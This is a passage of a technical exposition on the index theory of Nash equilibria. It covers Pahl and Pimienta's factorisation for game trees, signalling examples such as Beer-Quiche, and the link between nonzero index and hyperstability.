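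Pahl gives a full proof for every integer. Replacing u with s − it before taking the power gives index −m, and the pair s², t gives index 0. When the polynomials are translated into a game, the extra unknowns can be eliminated, so the game's equations have the same quotient algebra as the original polynomials and the same absolute value of the index. The eigenvalue formula shows that the signs also agree if one payoff difference is rescaled where necessary.

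An isolated equilibrium can have index 2 even in a small game. Let Alice and Bob have three strategies each and Critter five, and again let a, b and c be differences from a completely mixed profile. Let Critter's payoff differences be b₁ − a₁, b₂ − a₂, a₁b₁ − a₂b₂ and a₁b₂ + a₂b₁, Alice's be c₁ and c₂, and Bob's be c₃ and c₄. Setting all eight to 0 leaves a₁² − a₂² = 0 and 2a₁a₂ = 0, the equations for index 2 or −2. The sign of the index again depends on the sign of one payoff difference.

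It is not known whether a completely mixed equilibrium can have index 0 and still be payoff-robust, as some larger components are. Pahl expects such an equilibrium to exist outside the monogenic case. Datta's construction does not immediately provide one. A game has more payoffs to vary than the original polynomials have coefficients, so a root that survives every small change in the coefficients may correspond to an equilibrium that some small change in the payoffs removes.

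With two players, an isolated completely mixed equilibrium always has index +1 or −1, because the equations are linear. Govindan, von Schemde and von Stengel (2004) showed in *Symmetry and p-stability* that components can still have any index. Von Schemde explains a version of their construction that uses only the sum of the indices and an outside option. The outside option is an extra strategy for player 2 that always gives player 2 a payoff of 9 and player 1 a payoff of 0. Adding it replaces the equilibria in which player 2 would get less than 9 with a component in which player 2 chooses the outside option.

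A component with negative index can be constructed from the matching game in which both players get 10 for choosing the same one of k strategies. With an outside option added, the only equilibria outside the outside option's component are the k strict ones, each with index +1. Since the indices of all components sum to +1, the outside option's component has index 1 − k, which is −2 for three strategies.

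For positive indices, von Schemde uses the following game:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13, 13 | 7, 12 | 1, 14 |
| 2 | 12, 7 | 8, 8 | 2, 1 |
| 3 | 14, 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

The game has three equilibria. In one, both players mix their first two strategies equally and get a payoff of 10, and the index is −1. The other two are a strict equilibrium with payoff 8 and a completely mixed one with payoff 7.5, each with index +1. The outside option eliminates the two equilibria with index +1 and leaves the one with index −1, so the outside-option component has index 2. Higher indices can be obtained by placing k copies of the game along the diagonal of a larger table, with payoffs of 0 everywhere else. Then k equilibria of index −1 remain, and the outside-option component has index k + 1.

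For two-player games, a general method also computes the index of a component without a perturbation chosen for each case. Balthasar (2009), in *Geometry and equilibria in bimatrix games*, defines a lex-index for each extreme equilibrium, which is roughly a corner of a component. Balthasar describes the lex-index as an extension of the standard index, and the lex-indices of a component's extreme equilibria sum to the component's index. In the entry game, the Out segment has two corners, where player 2 plays r with probability 1/3 and with probability 1, and their lex-indices must sum to 0. The equilibrium (First, First) in von Schemde's family at t = 1, for which Shapley's formula wrongly gives +1, is the only corner of its component, so its lex-index equals the component's index, which is 0.

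## Computing the index of an outcome in an extensive-form game

Every game tree has a normal form, so methods for payoff tables also apply to trees, but the table can be far larger than the tree. Suppose player 1 picks one of 20 branches, and player 2 sees the branch and then picks one of two actions. This tree has only 40 end points. But a pure strategy for player 2 is a plan for all 20 branches, so player 2 has 2²⁰ pure strategies and the table has over a million columns.

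The components are also usually continua, like the Out segment of the entry game, even for generic end payoffs, and slight changes in those payoffs rarely break them up into isolated equilibria. The bonus that broke up the Out segment changed the table in a way that no change in the end payoffs can. In larger trees, most changes in the table are of this kind. The tree with 20 branches has 80 end payoffs, but its table has about 42 million payoffs.

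Pahl (2022), in *Strategic-Form Games and an Index Theory for Extensive-Form Games*, pointed out that when the game tree is fixed, the relevant perturbations are changes to the terminal payoffs. Surviving these perturbations is a weaker property than having a nonzero index, because the Out segment survives all sufficiently small ones even though its index is 0. A good method for computing the index in an extensive-form game would use only the tree and give the same result as the normal form.

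### Merging strategies with the same consequences

The tree behind the parallelogram mentioned earlier makes a useful example. Player 1 chooses Left or Right. After Left, player 2 can accept, which pays (7, 11), or refuse, which pays (0, 3). After Right, the players move simultaneously:

| | ℓ | r |
|---|---|---|
| T | 10, 15 | 1, 2 |
| B | 2, 1 | 8, 6 |

Play never passes through both Left and Right, so only the probability of accepting and the probability of ℓ matter in player 2's mixed strategy. Merging all strategies that agree on both probabilities turns the tetrahedron of mixed strategies into a square.

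A square is a *polytope*, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners. Pahl developed an index theory for games in which each player's strategy set is a polytope and payoffs are linear in each player's strategy. Ordinary games are the special case in which every polytope is a simplex. The Gül–Pearce–Stacchetti map still works, but it uses the nearest point of the polytope instead of the nearest point of the simplex.

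To find the polytopes without writing down the table, we can use *enabling strategies*, which Govindan and Wilson introduced in 2002. They are closely related to the sequence form that von Stengel had developed in 1996 for computing equilibria. For each end point, take the last action that a player chooses on the way there. The enabling strategy records the probability that the player's plan includes this action and all of the player's earlier actions on that path. If c₁(z) and c₂(z) are these probabilities for end point z, and c₀(z) is the probability that chance moves allow z, then a player's expected payoff is

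the sum over all z of (payoff at z) × c₀(z) × c₁(z) × c₂(z).

In the entry game, player 1's enabling strategy consists of the probabilities of Out, In-L and In-R. Out-L and Out-R merge automatically, so the rectangle of equilibria becomes a segment. In the tree with 20 branches, player 2's enabling strategy has only 20 independent probabilities. The number of last actions cannot exceed the number of end points, but the number of pure strategies can grow exponentially.

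Pahl proves that a component has the same index in the enabling form as in the normal form. Merging strategies therefore does not make a component look more robust than it is, even though it leaves fewer payoffs to vary.

### Requiring every action to have a small probability

The enabling form reduces the number of strategies, but we still need a way to count equilibria while changing only the end payoffs. Govindan and Wilson illustrate the difficulty with an example. Player 1 chooses T, which pays (2, 2), or B, after which player 2 chooses between L, which pays (3, 3), and R, which pays (1, 1).

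One equilibrium outcome is B followed by L. In the other, player 1 plays T because player 2 would choose R with probability at least 1/2. The equilibria with this second outcome form a segment, and they still form a segment after any small change in the six end payoffs. The pairs of payoffs and equilibria near this segment therefore form a seven-dimensional set. No homeomorphism can map that set into the six-dimensional space of payoffs, so the structure theorem fails.

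Govindan and Wilson recover the theorem by restricting each player to a slightly smaller polytope inside the original one. In effect, each player must give every action at least a small probability. Pahl proves that if the restriction is slight enough, the degrees of the restricted equilibria near a component add up to the component's index.

In the example, player 1 must now play B occasionally, so player 2's choice affects player 2's payoff. Player 2 therefore plays R as rarely as the restriction allows, so B gives player 1 a payoff of nearly 3 and player 1 no longer wants to play T. No restricted equilibrium is near the T component, so its index is 0. The outcome with B and L has index +1.

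This method works for any number of players. However, if some restricted equilibria remain near the component, one has to find them all and compute a determinant for each. These determinants are much smaller than those for the normal form, but the work can still be considerable.

### Splitting the index into three factors

For two-player games, Pahl and Pimienta found a way to use smaller games to compute the index of a component with a single outcome. A part of the tree is *on the path* if the players reach it with positive probability under that outcome. Their method uses three games.

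Removing the branches that have probability 0 under the outcome gives a pruned tree. The component's behaviour on the path of play is an equilibrium of this tree, and the first factor is the index of that equilibrium there.

The second is player 1's *excluded game*, in which player 1 chooses among the pure strategies that take play off the path. Player 2 chooses a plan for the points off the path and behaves on the path as in the equilibrium. The payoffs are the expected payoffs in the whole tree.

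The third is player 2's excluded game, with the roles reversed. An excluded game need not be a subtree, because after a deviation the opponent may be unable to tell exactly what has happened.

An equilibrium needs off-path plans that deter deviation. Player 1's *supporting polytope* is the set of profiles in player 1's excluded game in which player 2's plan leaves every deviation paying player 1 no more than the equilibrium does. It places no restriction on which deviation player 1 chooses. Its index is the sum of the indices of the excluded game's equilibria that lie inside it. The formula is then

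index of the component = index of on-path play × index of player 1's supporting polytope × index of player 2's supporting polytope.

A player who has no way to leave the path contributes a factor of 1.

An equilibrium of an excluded game lies in the supporting polytope exactly when it gives the deviating player a payoff no higher than the original outcome does. This test is enough because the player is already using a best deviation in that equilibrium, so no other deviation would give a higher payoff. If every deviation gives the player less than the original outcome whatever the opponent does, all equilibria of the excluded game lie in the polytope and the factor is +1.

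In the entry game, only Out is on the path of the Out component, so on-path play has index +1. Player 2 never moves on the path and has no excluded game. Player 1's excluded game is the Battle of the Sexes, whose equilibria give player 1 payoffs of 3, 1 and 3/4. Out gives player 1 a payoff of 2, so the supporting polytope contains the equilibria with payoffs 1 and 3/4. Their indices are +1 and −1, so the polytope has index 0, and therefore so does the Out component. Subtraction gave the same answer but required knowing the other component.

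The calculation also shows how the index depends on player 1's payoff from staying out:

| Player 1's payoff from Out | Equilibria in the supporting polytope | Index of the Out component |
|---|---|---|
| below 3/4 | none possible | no such component |
| between 3/4 and 1 | mixed | −1 |
| between 1 and 3 | mixed and (R, r) | 0 |
| above 3 | all three | +1 |

The second row explains the index of −1 that we found earlier when Out paid 0.9.

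Adding a duplicate strategy provides another check. Suppose that after In, player 1 can also choose a lottery that gives the Out payoffs with probability 3/4 and otherwise has the same result as L. This lottery duplicates a mixture of Out and In-L, so adding it cannot change the index, but it does change the excluded game. The lottery gives player 1 at least 1.5, so R, which gives at most 1, is never a best reply. Player 2 therefore prefers ℓ, and the only equilibrium left is (L, ℓ), where player 1 gets 3. As Pahl and Pimienta note, the supporting polytope now contains no equilibrium, so its index is again 0.

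### A tree with four outcomes

The entry game does not show what on-path play can contribute, because nobody randomises on the path. In the tree with Left and Right, the simultaneous game after Right has two strict equilibria, which pay player 1 10 and 8, and a mixed one that pays player 1 5.2. The whole tree has four equilibrium outcomes:

| Outcome | Player 1's payoff | Index of on-path play | Index of player 1's supporting polytope | Index of the component |
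|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, then (T, ℓ) | 10 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Right, then (B, r) | 8 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Right, then the mixed equilibrium | 5.2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Left, then accept | 7 | +1 | −1 | −1 |

Player 2's factor is +1 in every row, because player 2 either cannot leave the path or gets a lower payoff by doing so.

In the first two rows, player 1 can get at most 7 by deviating, so no deviation is profitable whatever player 2 plans. In the third row, player 1 would gain by choosing Left unless player 2 refuses often enough. But if player 1 chose Left, player 2 would do better to accept. The only equilibrium of the excluded game therefore gives player 1 a payoff of 7, which is more than 5.2, and the supporting polytope contains no equilibrium.

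In the last row, the excluded game is the simultaneous game after Right. Two of its equilibria give player 1 a payoff above 7, so only the mixed one, with index −1, lies in the polytope. The four indices add up to +1, as required.

On-path play always has index +1 or −1 in a two-player game that satisfies the assumptions below. The outcome gives every end point of the pruned tree positive probability, so it corresponds to exactly one enabling strategy for each player, in the interior of that player's polytope. Pahl and Pimienta place a small simplex around each of these strategies and treat its corners as pure strategies. In the resulting ordinary two-player game, the equilibrium is isolated and completely mixed, so its index is +1 or −1. A component's index can therefore be 0 only if at least one supporting polytope has index 0.

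The same construction works with more than two players for isolated outcomes with full support, meaning outcomes that give every end point of the tree positive probability. Pahl uses it to turn the tree into a normal-form game, to which the algebraic formula of the previous section applies. The index of such an outcome can then be 0.

### Why the indices multiply

Pahl and Pimienta derive the formula by adding a chance move that occasionally forces a player to deviate. A player who must deviate knows it, but the opponent does not. If the probability of a forced deviation is 0, the new game is equivalent to the original. A tiny positive probability changes the payoffs only slightly, so the total index near the component stays the same.

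Near the component, no player deviates voluntarily, because doing so is an inferior reply, so we can delete all voluntary deviations. Player 2's plans for points off the path now matter only when chance forces player 1 to deviate, so these plans and player 1's forced choices form player 1's excluded game. Reversing the players gives player 2's excluded game. On the path, each player almost always faces an opponent who is not deviating, so on-path choices are best replies in the pruned tree. The players are in effect playing three independent games (the two excluded games and the pruned tree), and the indices of independent games multiply.

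This argument needs two assumptions, Pahl and Pimienta's A.1 and A.2. A.1 requires the component to have a single outcome, and its on-path behaviour to form a complete component of the pruned tree. A.2 requires each supporting polytope to have the full dimension of the excluded game's strategy set. It also requires every equilibrium inside the polytope to give the deviating player a strictly lower payoff than the original outcome does.

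Without the strict inequality, an equilibrium of the excluded game could lie on the boundary of the polytope, and a tiny change in payoffs could move it inside or outside. In the entry game this happens when player 1's payoff from Out is exactly 3/4, 1 or 3. At these values the Out component merges with an equilibrium in which player 1 enters, so A.1 fails as well.

A.1 can hold when A.2 does not. In one of Pahl and Pimienta's examples, player 1 gets 1 on the equilibrium path and has only one deviation. Player 2 has two replies to it, with payoffs (1, 1) and (3/2, 0). Player 2 prefers the first, so player 1 gets the same payoff from deviating as in equilibrium.

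Both assumptions hold for generic end payoffs, because each kind of failure requires a coincidence among the payoffs. But game trees in economics often contain such coincidences by design, so the assumptions still need checking.

### Beer or quiche

Signalling games are a natural use for the formula, because their components typically differ in how the receiver would react to a message that nobody sends. In the Beer-Quiche game, which Cho and Kreps introduced in 1987, the sender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1. The sender knows which and chooses beer or quiche for breakfast. The receiver sees only the breakfast and decides whether to fight. In each cell below, the sender's payoff comes first:

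| Sender's type and breakfast | Receiver does not fight | Receiver fights |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, beer | 3, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Strong, quiche | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Weak, beer | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Weak, quiche | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The strong type prefers beer, the weak type prefers quiche, and both would rather avoid a fight. The receiver wants to fight only the weak type.

There are two equilibrium outcomes. In one, both types have beer and the receiver does not fight. In the other, both have quiche and the receiver does not fight. The strong type does not switch to beer in the second outcome because the receiver would fight a beer drinker with probability at least 1/2.

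Pooling on quiche gives the sender an expected payoff of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 2.1. The sender can deviate by having beer as one type or as both. In the sender's excluded game, the receiver's only choice is how to respond to beer:

| Who has beer | Receiver does not fight | Receiver fights |
|---|---|---|
| Only the strong type | 3, 0.9 | 1.2, 0 |
| Only the weak type | 2, 0.9 | 1.8, 1 |
| Both types | 2.9, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.1 |

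The last row is always worse for the sender than the first, which leaves a two-by-two game with three equilibria:

- Only the strong type has beer and the receiver does not fight. The sender gets 3.
- Only the weak type has beer and the receiver fights. The sender gets 1.8, or 9/5.
- The sender chooses the first row with probability 1/10 and the second with probability 9/10, and the receiver fights with probability 5/8. The sender gets 1.875, or 15/8.

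The first gives a payoff of more than 2.1 and lies outside the supporting polytope. The second is strict and has index +1, and the third has index −1, so the polytope has index 0. The outcome in which both types have quiche therefore also has index 0, as Pahl and Pimienta conclude.

The outcome in which both types have beer gives the sender a payoff of 2.9. The sender's best deviation is for only the weak type to have quiche, whatever the receiver does in response. A receiver who expects this deviation fights after quiche, which gives the sender 2.8. These two strategies form the only equilibrium of the excluded game, and it lies in the polytope, so the factor is +1. The receiver loses by fighting after beer, so the other two factors are also +1 and the outcome has index +1.

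Pahl also obtains the index of 0 by requiring every action to have at least a small minimum probability. Near the quiche component, the weak type gets almost 3 from quiche and at most 2 from beer, so it chooses beer with the minimum probability. The strong type chooses beer at least as often. A sender who chooses beer is therefore weak with probability at most 0.1, so the receiver prefers not to fight. The strong type then prefers beer, so no equilibrium of the restricted game is near the component.

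### Education as a signal

Pahl and Pimienta also analyse a small version of Michael Spence's job-market model. A worker has low ability with probability 0.6 and high ability with probability 0.4, and chooses little or much education. An employer sees the education but not the ability, and offers a low or a high wage. The employer gets 1 for matching the wage to the ability and 0 otherwise. With little education, either type of worker gets 3 from the low wage and 4 from the high one. With much education, the high-ability type gets 2 from the low wage and 4 from the high one, and the low-ability type gets 0 and 2.

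In one outcome, only the high type gets much education and the wage depends on education. This is a strict equilibrium, so its index is +1. In the other, neither type gets much education and the employer offers the low wage, which gives the worker a payoff of 3.

In the worker's excluded game for this second outcome, the worker's best deviation is always for only the high type to get much education. The employer then offers a well-educated worker the high wage, and the worker's expected payoff is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 4 = 3.4. These strategies form the excluded game's only equilibrium. Their payoff exceeds 3, so the supporting polytope contains no equilibrium and the pooling outcome has index 0.

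### Repeating a game twice

Repeated games have very large normal forms, but their excluded games are often copies of the stage game. In another example of Pahl and Pimienta, two players twice play a stage game in which each chooses X or Y. If both choose X, the payoffs are (4, 1). If both choose Y, they are (1, 4). Otherwise both players get 0. The stage game has two strict equilibria and a mixed one in which each player's expected payoff is 0.8. The players see the first result before they play again, and their payoffs are summed over the two stages.

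Suppose the players choose (X, X) in both stages, for total payoffs of (8, 2). A player who deviates only in the second stage gets 0 there instead of 4 or 1, which is an inferior reply that we can ignore. A player who deviates in the first stage gets 0 in that stage, and then both players play the stage game once more. Both excluded games are therefore copies of the stage game.

Player 1 can get at most 4 by deviating, which is less than 8, so player 1's factor is +1. Player 2 gets only 2 from the outcome. The equilibria of the stage game give player 2 payoffs of 1, 0.8 and 4. The payoff of 4 comes from (Y, Y) and exceeds 2, so (Y, Y) lies outside the supporting polytope. The other two equilibria have indices +1 and −1, which sum to 0, so player 2's factor is 0 and the outcome has index 0. By symmetry, playing (Y, Y) twice also has index 0.

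If the players alternate, playing (X, X) first and (Y, Y) second or the reverse, each gets 5 in total. A player who deviates in the first stage gets at most 4. All equilibria of both excluded games therefore lie in the supporting polytopes, and each alternating outcome has index +1.

A strict equilibrium followed by the mixed one also has index 0. After (X, X), for instance, player 2's total is 1.8, so the polytope still excludes only (Y, Y). In all other components, both players randomise in the first stage. Pahl and Pimienta show that each of these components has a nonzero index, and since the two alternating outcomes contribute +2, their indices must add up to −1. Van Damme studied this repeated game in 1989 and expected finding all its stable outcomes to be laborious.

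### When a component has more than one outcome

The formula does not apply if a component contains several outcomes. In that case we change the end payoffs slightly, so that the component breaks up into components with one outcome each. We then compute their indices and add them.

A simple example is the entry game in which player 1's payoff from Out is exactly 1. If player 2 plays r, player 1 is indifferent between Out and In-R, so the component contains Out, In-R followed by r, and every mixture of the two. If we raise the Out payoff to 1.01, only the Out component remains nearby, and its index is 0. If we lower it to 0.99, the Out component remains with index −1, and the strict equilibrium (In-R, r) remains with index +1. The sum is 0 either way, but counting only the Out component after lowering the payoff would give −1.

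This mistake is easier to make in a larger game. Pahl and Pimienta consider a second twice-repeated game, in which each player chooses A, B or C at each stage:

| Choices of players 1 and 2 | Stage payoffs |
|---|---|
| (A, A) | 4, 4 |
| (B, B) | 3, 1 |
| (C, C) | 1, 3 |
| (C, A) | 2, 2 |
| any other combination | 0, 0 |

(C, A) is not an equilibrium of the stage game, but the players can play it in the first stage by following it with (A, A) in the second and punishing deviations with a worse equilibrium. Each player then gets 2 + 4 = 6. Player 2 also gets 3 + 3 = 6 if the players choose (C, C) twice, so player 2 can mix between A and C in the first stage, and the component contains a continuum of outcomes.

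Pahl and Pimienta remove the tie by lowering player 2's first-stage payoff at (C, C) to 3 − ε. Player 1's best deviation is to choose A in the first stage, which gives player 1 a payoff of 4 there, so deviating is unprofitable if player 1 gets at most 2 in the second stage. Five of the stage game's seven equilibria meet this condition: (C, C) and the completely mixed equilibrium, each with index +1, and three equilibria that mix two strategies, each with index −1. Player 1's factor is therefore −1.

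Player 2's best deviation is to choose C first, which is unprofitable if player 2's second-stage payoff is at most 3 + ε. This condition rules out only (A, A), so player 2's factor is 0. Without the change, the limit would be exactly 3, which is player 2's payoff from (C, C), and assumption A.2 would fail.

The outcome with (C, A) and then (A, A) thus has index 0 in the changed game. Pahl and Pimienta assign this index to the whole original component because, they argue, no other outcome remains nearby. But playing (C, C) twice belonged to the original component and is still an equilibrium after the change. The original component's index is therefore the sum of the indices of all the equilibrium components that remain near it, and the calculation for (C, A) gives only one term of that sum.

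## What a nonzero index guarantees about robustness

A component is *payoff-robust* if every game with slightly changed payoffs has an equilibrium near it. A prediction that vanishes when one payoff changes by a millionth is of little use. Every component with a nonzero index is payoff-robust. Some components with index 0 are too, so only a stronger kind of robustness could be equivalent to having a nonzero index.

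### Why a component with nonzero index cannot vanish

Klaus Ritzberger proved in 1994 that a component with nonzero index is payoff-robust. At every profile on the boundary of a small neighbourhood of the component, some player can gain at least δ > 0 by deviating. Payoff changes smaller than δ/2 therefore preserve the sum of the indices of the equilibrium components inside the neighbourhood. If that sum is nonzero, the perturbed game has an equilibrium there.

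Govindan and Wilson extend this argument to all equivalent games at once. They start from a game without duplicates, so every equivalent game contains all the original pure strategies. Each profile of a larger equivalent game gives the same payoffs as the corresponding profile of the original. If the original profile is on the boundary, some player can therefore still gain at least δ by switching to one of the original pure strategies. The same δ works however many duplicates we add. Because duplicates also leave the index unchanged, an equilibrium must remain nearby in every equivalent game whose payoffs change by less than δ/2.

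A component is *hyperstable* if it is payoff-robust in every equivalent game. Kohlberg and Mertens introduced this requirement in 1986 because a prediction should not depend on how we write a game down. For example, a player who can toss a coin between L and R has the same options whether or not the coin toss has its own row in the table.

### A robust component with index 0

Wilson and Govindan (1996), in *A sufficient condition for invariance of essential components*, showed that a nonzero degree is enough for payoff-robustness to carry over to equivalent games. They also conjectured that the payoff-robust components are exactly those with nonzero index. Hauk and Hurkens (1999), in *On Forward Induction and Evolutionary and Strategic Stability*, refuted the conjecture with a two-player game. Player 1 can choose Out, which gives both players 0, or enter and play this game:

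| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 5, 4 | −15, 0 | −11, 2 |
| M | −23, 0 | −1, 8 | 3, 1 |
| B | −1, 2 | −21, −2 | 1, 3 |

The game after entry has five equilibria, but only (T, L) gives player 1 a positive payoff. The whole game therefore has two components. One is (T, L), which is strict and has index +1. The other, in which player 1 stays out, must have index 0.

Player 1 is willing to stay out if T, M and B all pay at most 0 against player 2's mixture. In the triangle of player 2's mixed strategies, the mixtures that satisfy this condition form a hexagon. To remove the Out component, we have to break the tie between player 2's payoffs in the Out row, since small changes elsewhere only shift the hexagon slightly. Suppose that when player 1 stays out, player 2 gets 0 from C, λ from L and ρ from R, where λ and ρ are small and may be negative. There is always an equilibrium nearby:

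| Bonuses | What player 1 occasionally plays instead of Out | Player 2's probabilities of L, C and R |
|---|---|---|
| λ ≤ 0 and ρ ≤ 0 | nothing | 0, 1, 0 |
| ρ ≥ 0 and ρ ≥ 7λ/8 | M | 0, 3/4, 1/4 |
| λ ≥ 0 and ρ ≤ 7λ/8 | M and B | 31/282, 10/282, 241/282 |

In the second row, the bonus gives player 2 a reason to play R, and player 1 would respond to R by entering with M. But player 2 much prefers C to R when player 1 plays M, so player 1 can offset the bonus by playing M with probability about ρ/7. In the entry game, nothing offsets a bonus for ℓ, because player 1 would respond to ℓ with In-L, which makes ℓ even better for player 2.

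The index is nevertheless 0. We can plot the bonuses as a point (λ, ρ) in the plane, and each corner of the hexagon belongs to an equilibrium for a certain range of directions from the origin. As we go once around the hexagon, these directions turn clockwise by about 399° over three of the corners and then back by the same amount over the other three. The degree counts net turns, so it is 0. But each half covers more than a full circle, so every direction has an equilibrium. The equilibria in the table have index +1, and every generic small change also leaves at least one nearby equilibrium with index −1.

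### One duplicate strategy removes it

Hauk and Hurkens then add a duplicate strategy z for player 2, equivalent to playing L with probability 61/81 and C with probability 20/81. Its payoffs are about (0.06, 3.01) against T, (−17.57, 1.98) against M and (−5.94, 1.01) against B. If player 2 gets a tiny bonus for playing z when player 1 stays out, the only equilibrium left is (T, L), however small the bonus is.

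An equilibrium in which player 1 stays out with positive probability would have to be one of five kinds:

| What player 1 mixes with Out | What player 2 can then use | Why this is not an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | z | T pays 5/81, which is more than Out |
| T | L and z | T pays more than Out |
| M | C and z | M pays less than Out |
| B | R and z | if B pays 0, M pays more than 0 |
| M and B | C, R and z | no such mixture makes M and B both pay 0 |

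(Player 1 cannot mix T with M or B as well as Out, because M and B pay less than 0 whenever T pays exactly 0 and neither of them pays more.)

The probabilities in z are chosen so that the ratio of C's probability to L's, 20/61, is slightly below 1/3 and slightly above 10/31. T has a payoff of 0 against a mixture of L and C when this ratio is 1/3, and the lower ratio in z makes T profitable. M and B both have a payoff of 0 only against the mixture in the last row of the earlier table, where the ratio is 10/31. Player 2 cannot play that mixture, because all of L's probability now comes from z and adding C or R cannot lower the ratio.

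The Out component is therefore payoff-robust but not hyperstable. This game contradicts Ritzberger and Jörgen Weibull's 1995 claim that every payoff-robust set contains a hyperstable one. Hauk and Hurkens left open whether a component with index 0 could be robust in every equivalent game. The revised conjecture is that it cannot, which would make the hyperstable components exactly those with nonzero index.

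### One bound for all equivalent games

The definition of hyperstability allows the size of the safe payoff changes to depend on the equivalent game. Suppose changes below 0.1 are safe with ten duplicates, changes below 0.01 with a hundred, and so on, with the bound shrinking towards 0. The component would be hyperstable, but no single bound would work for every equivalent game. A component is *uniformly hyperstable* if there is such a bound. The two definitions differ only in the order of their quantifiers:

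- Hyperstable: for every neighbourhood and every equivalent game, there is a δ such that all changes smaller than δ leave an equilibrium in the neighbourhood.
- Uniformly hyperstable: for every neighbourhood, there is a δ such that, in every equivalent game, all changes smaller than δ leave an equilibrium in the neighbourhood.

The proof for nonzero index gave the same δ for all equivalent games, so components with nonzero index are uniformly hyperstable. *Characterization of Hyperstability*, a 2004 draft by Govindan and Wilson, announced that a component is hyperstable if and only if its index is nonzero, which von Schemde had already proved for two-player games with an outside option. But in the draft's definition of hyperstability, δ is chosen before the equivalent game, so the draft's theorem is about uniform hyperstability. *Essential Equilibria* (Govindan and Wilson, 2005) states the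 result explicitly for uniform hyperstability.

According to this theorem, if a component has index 0, then for every δ some equivalent game can be changed by less than δ so that no equilibrium remains near the component. The equivalent game may become larger as δ shrinks. In the Hauk–Hurkens game this was unnecessary, since z worked for every bonus size.

### How to build a game with no equilibrium nearby

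If a component has index 0, there is a continuous function that stays close to the best replies and has no fixed point near the component. The 2004 draft constructs a change in the payoffs that makes players' best replies follow this function.

One obstacle is that the function's recommendation to a player may depend on that player's own current strategy, but best replies depend only on the other players' strategies. Govindan and Wilson solve this by duplicating strategies. Each player also chooses from a copy of the next player's strategies, and this second choice affects nobody's payoff. The function can then use this second choice in place of the next player's own strategy. The two must agree at a fixed point, so the change creates no new fixed points.

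The function can now be turned into small bonuses that depend on the profile, so that no profile near the component is an equilibrium under its own bonuses. This still does not define a finite game, because expected payoffs in a finite game are linear in each player's probabilities, while the bonuses can vary in any continuous way. Govindan and Wilson therefore divide each player's set of mixed strategies into small cells and add every corner of every cell as a duplicate pure strategy. They can then set bonuses separately for each combination of corners, and mixing the corners of a cell interpolates between them. If the cells are small enough, the interpolated bonuses are close to the desired ones.

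However, a player could produce the same mixed strategy by mixing corners that are far apart, and the interpolation would then be wrong. A tiny payoff penalty for each corner prevents this. Suppose a player has two original strategies, the corners give the second one probability 0, 0.1, 0.2, and so on up to 1, and the penalty is a small constant c times the square of that probability. To use the second strategy with probability 0.25, the player can mix 0.2 and 0.3 equally, for an average penalty of 0.065c, or mix 0 and 1, for an average penalty of 0.25c. Mixing the nearest corners gives the smallest penalty, and a suitable convex penalty function has the same effect in higher dimensions.

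Smaller bonuses generally require a function closer to the best replies, and therefore smaller cells and more duplicate strategies. This is why the construction proves a theorem about uniform hyperstability but does not settle the question for the original definition.

### Two-player game trees

Pahl and Pimienta proved the conjecture under the original definition for two-player game trees with generic end payoffs. In these trees, a component is hyperstable if and only if its index is nonzero. The full conjecture also covers games with more players and games with nongeneric payoffs.

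The proof uses a chance move. If a component has index 0, at least one of its supporting polytopes has index 0. By the uniform theorem, some equivalent version of the corresponding excluded game has a small payoff change that leaves no equilibrium in the polytope. Let Nature select this changed excluded game with probability η and the original game otherwise. The payoffs of the whole game change in proportion to η, but plans for points off the path matter only when Nature selects the changed game, so the same plans are best replies however small η is. We can therefore make the overall change as small as we like without adding more duplicates, and one equivalent game is enough for all sizes of change.

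In the entry game, for example, suppose player 1 can also choose a lottery that gives the Out payoffs with probability 3/4 and otherwise has the same result as In-L. With probability η, Nature removes Out from player 1's options, and only player 1 learns this. Player 1 then never chooses In-R, because it always pays less than the lottery. If player 1 stays out whenever Out is available, player 2's choice matters only when Nature has intervened, so player 2 chooses ℓ. But player 1 then prefers to enter even when Out is available, so no equilibrium remains near the Out component for any positive η. For every η, player 1 has 4 × 3 = 12 plans, with four choices when Out is available and three when it is not. When η is 0, plans that differ only in the response to Nature's intervention are duplicates.

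For monogenic equilibria, as we saw earlier, the converse holds without any duplicates.

### Which equilibria can appear near a component

The index also limits what a component can turn into when payoffs change. In 1953, Barrett O'Neill showed what a connected set of fixed points in a Euclidean space of at least two dimensions can turn into when the map changes. If we choose finitely many points in the set and assign them any integers that add up to the set's index, an arbitrarily small change in the map can make these points the only fixed points nearby, with the chosen integers as their indices.

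A nearby map need not come from a nearby game, so the theorem does not apply directly to payoffs. *O'Neill's Theorem for Games* adapts it by adding duplicate strategies before changing the payoffs. Suppose we choose completely mixed profiles close enough to the component and assign each an index of +1 or −1, with the indices summing to the component's index. We can then add duplicates and change the payoffs so that the equilibria near the component correspond exactly to these profiles.

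The paper illustrates this with a game from Kohlberg and Mertens:

| | L | R | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | 1, −1 | −2, −2 | 0, −1 |
| t | 1, 1 | −1, 1 | 0, −1 |
| m | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | 0, 0 |

The game's equilibria form a closed loop of six segments. The loop is the only component, so its index is +1. On one of these segments, player 2 plays L and player 1 mixes t and b in any proportion. At the segment's midpoint, t and b are equally likely.

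Add a duplicate L′ of L, and give player 1 a small bonus for playing t against M or R. With suitable small changes in the other payoffs, m, M and R can never be part of an equilibrium, which leaves t and b against L and L′. Because L and L′ are duplicates, tiny bonuses determine the rest of the game. In one version, player 1 gets a bonus ε for the pairs (t, L) and (b, L′), and player 2 gets one for the other two pairs:

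| | L | L′ |
|---|---|---|
| t | 1 + ε, 1 | 1, 1 + ε |
| b | 1, −1 + ε | 1 + ε, −1 |

This is a version of matching pennies. Its only equilibrium mixes each pair of strategies equally and corresponds to the midpoint, now with index +1. If both players instead get their bonuses for (t, L) and (b, L′), the game resembles the Battle of the Sexes. It has two strict equilibria, which correspond to the ends of the segment, and a mixed one with index −1, which again corresponds to the midpoint.

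If a component has index +2, any generic small change to the game leaves at least two equilibria near it, and the theorem lets us choose a change that leaves exactly two, wherever we like. If the index is 0, we can choose a change that leaves no equilibria nearby, which is Govindan and Wilson's result.

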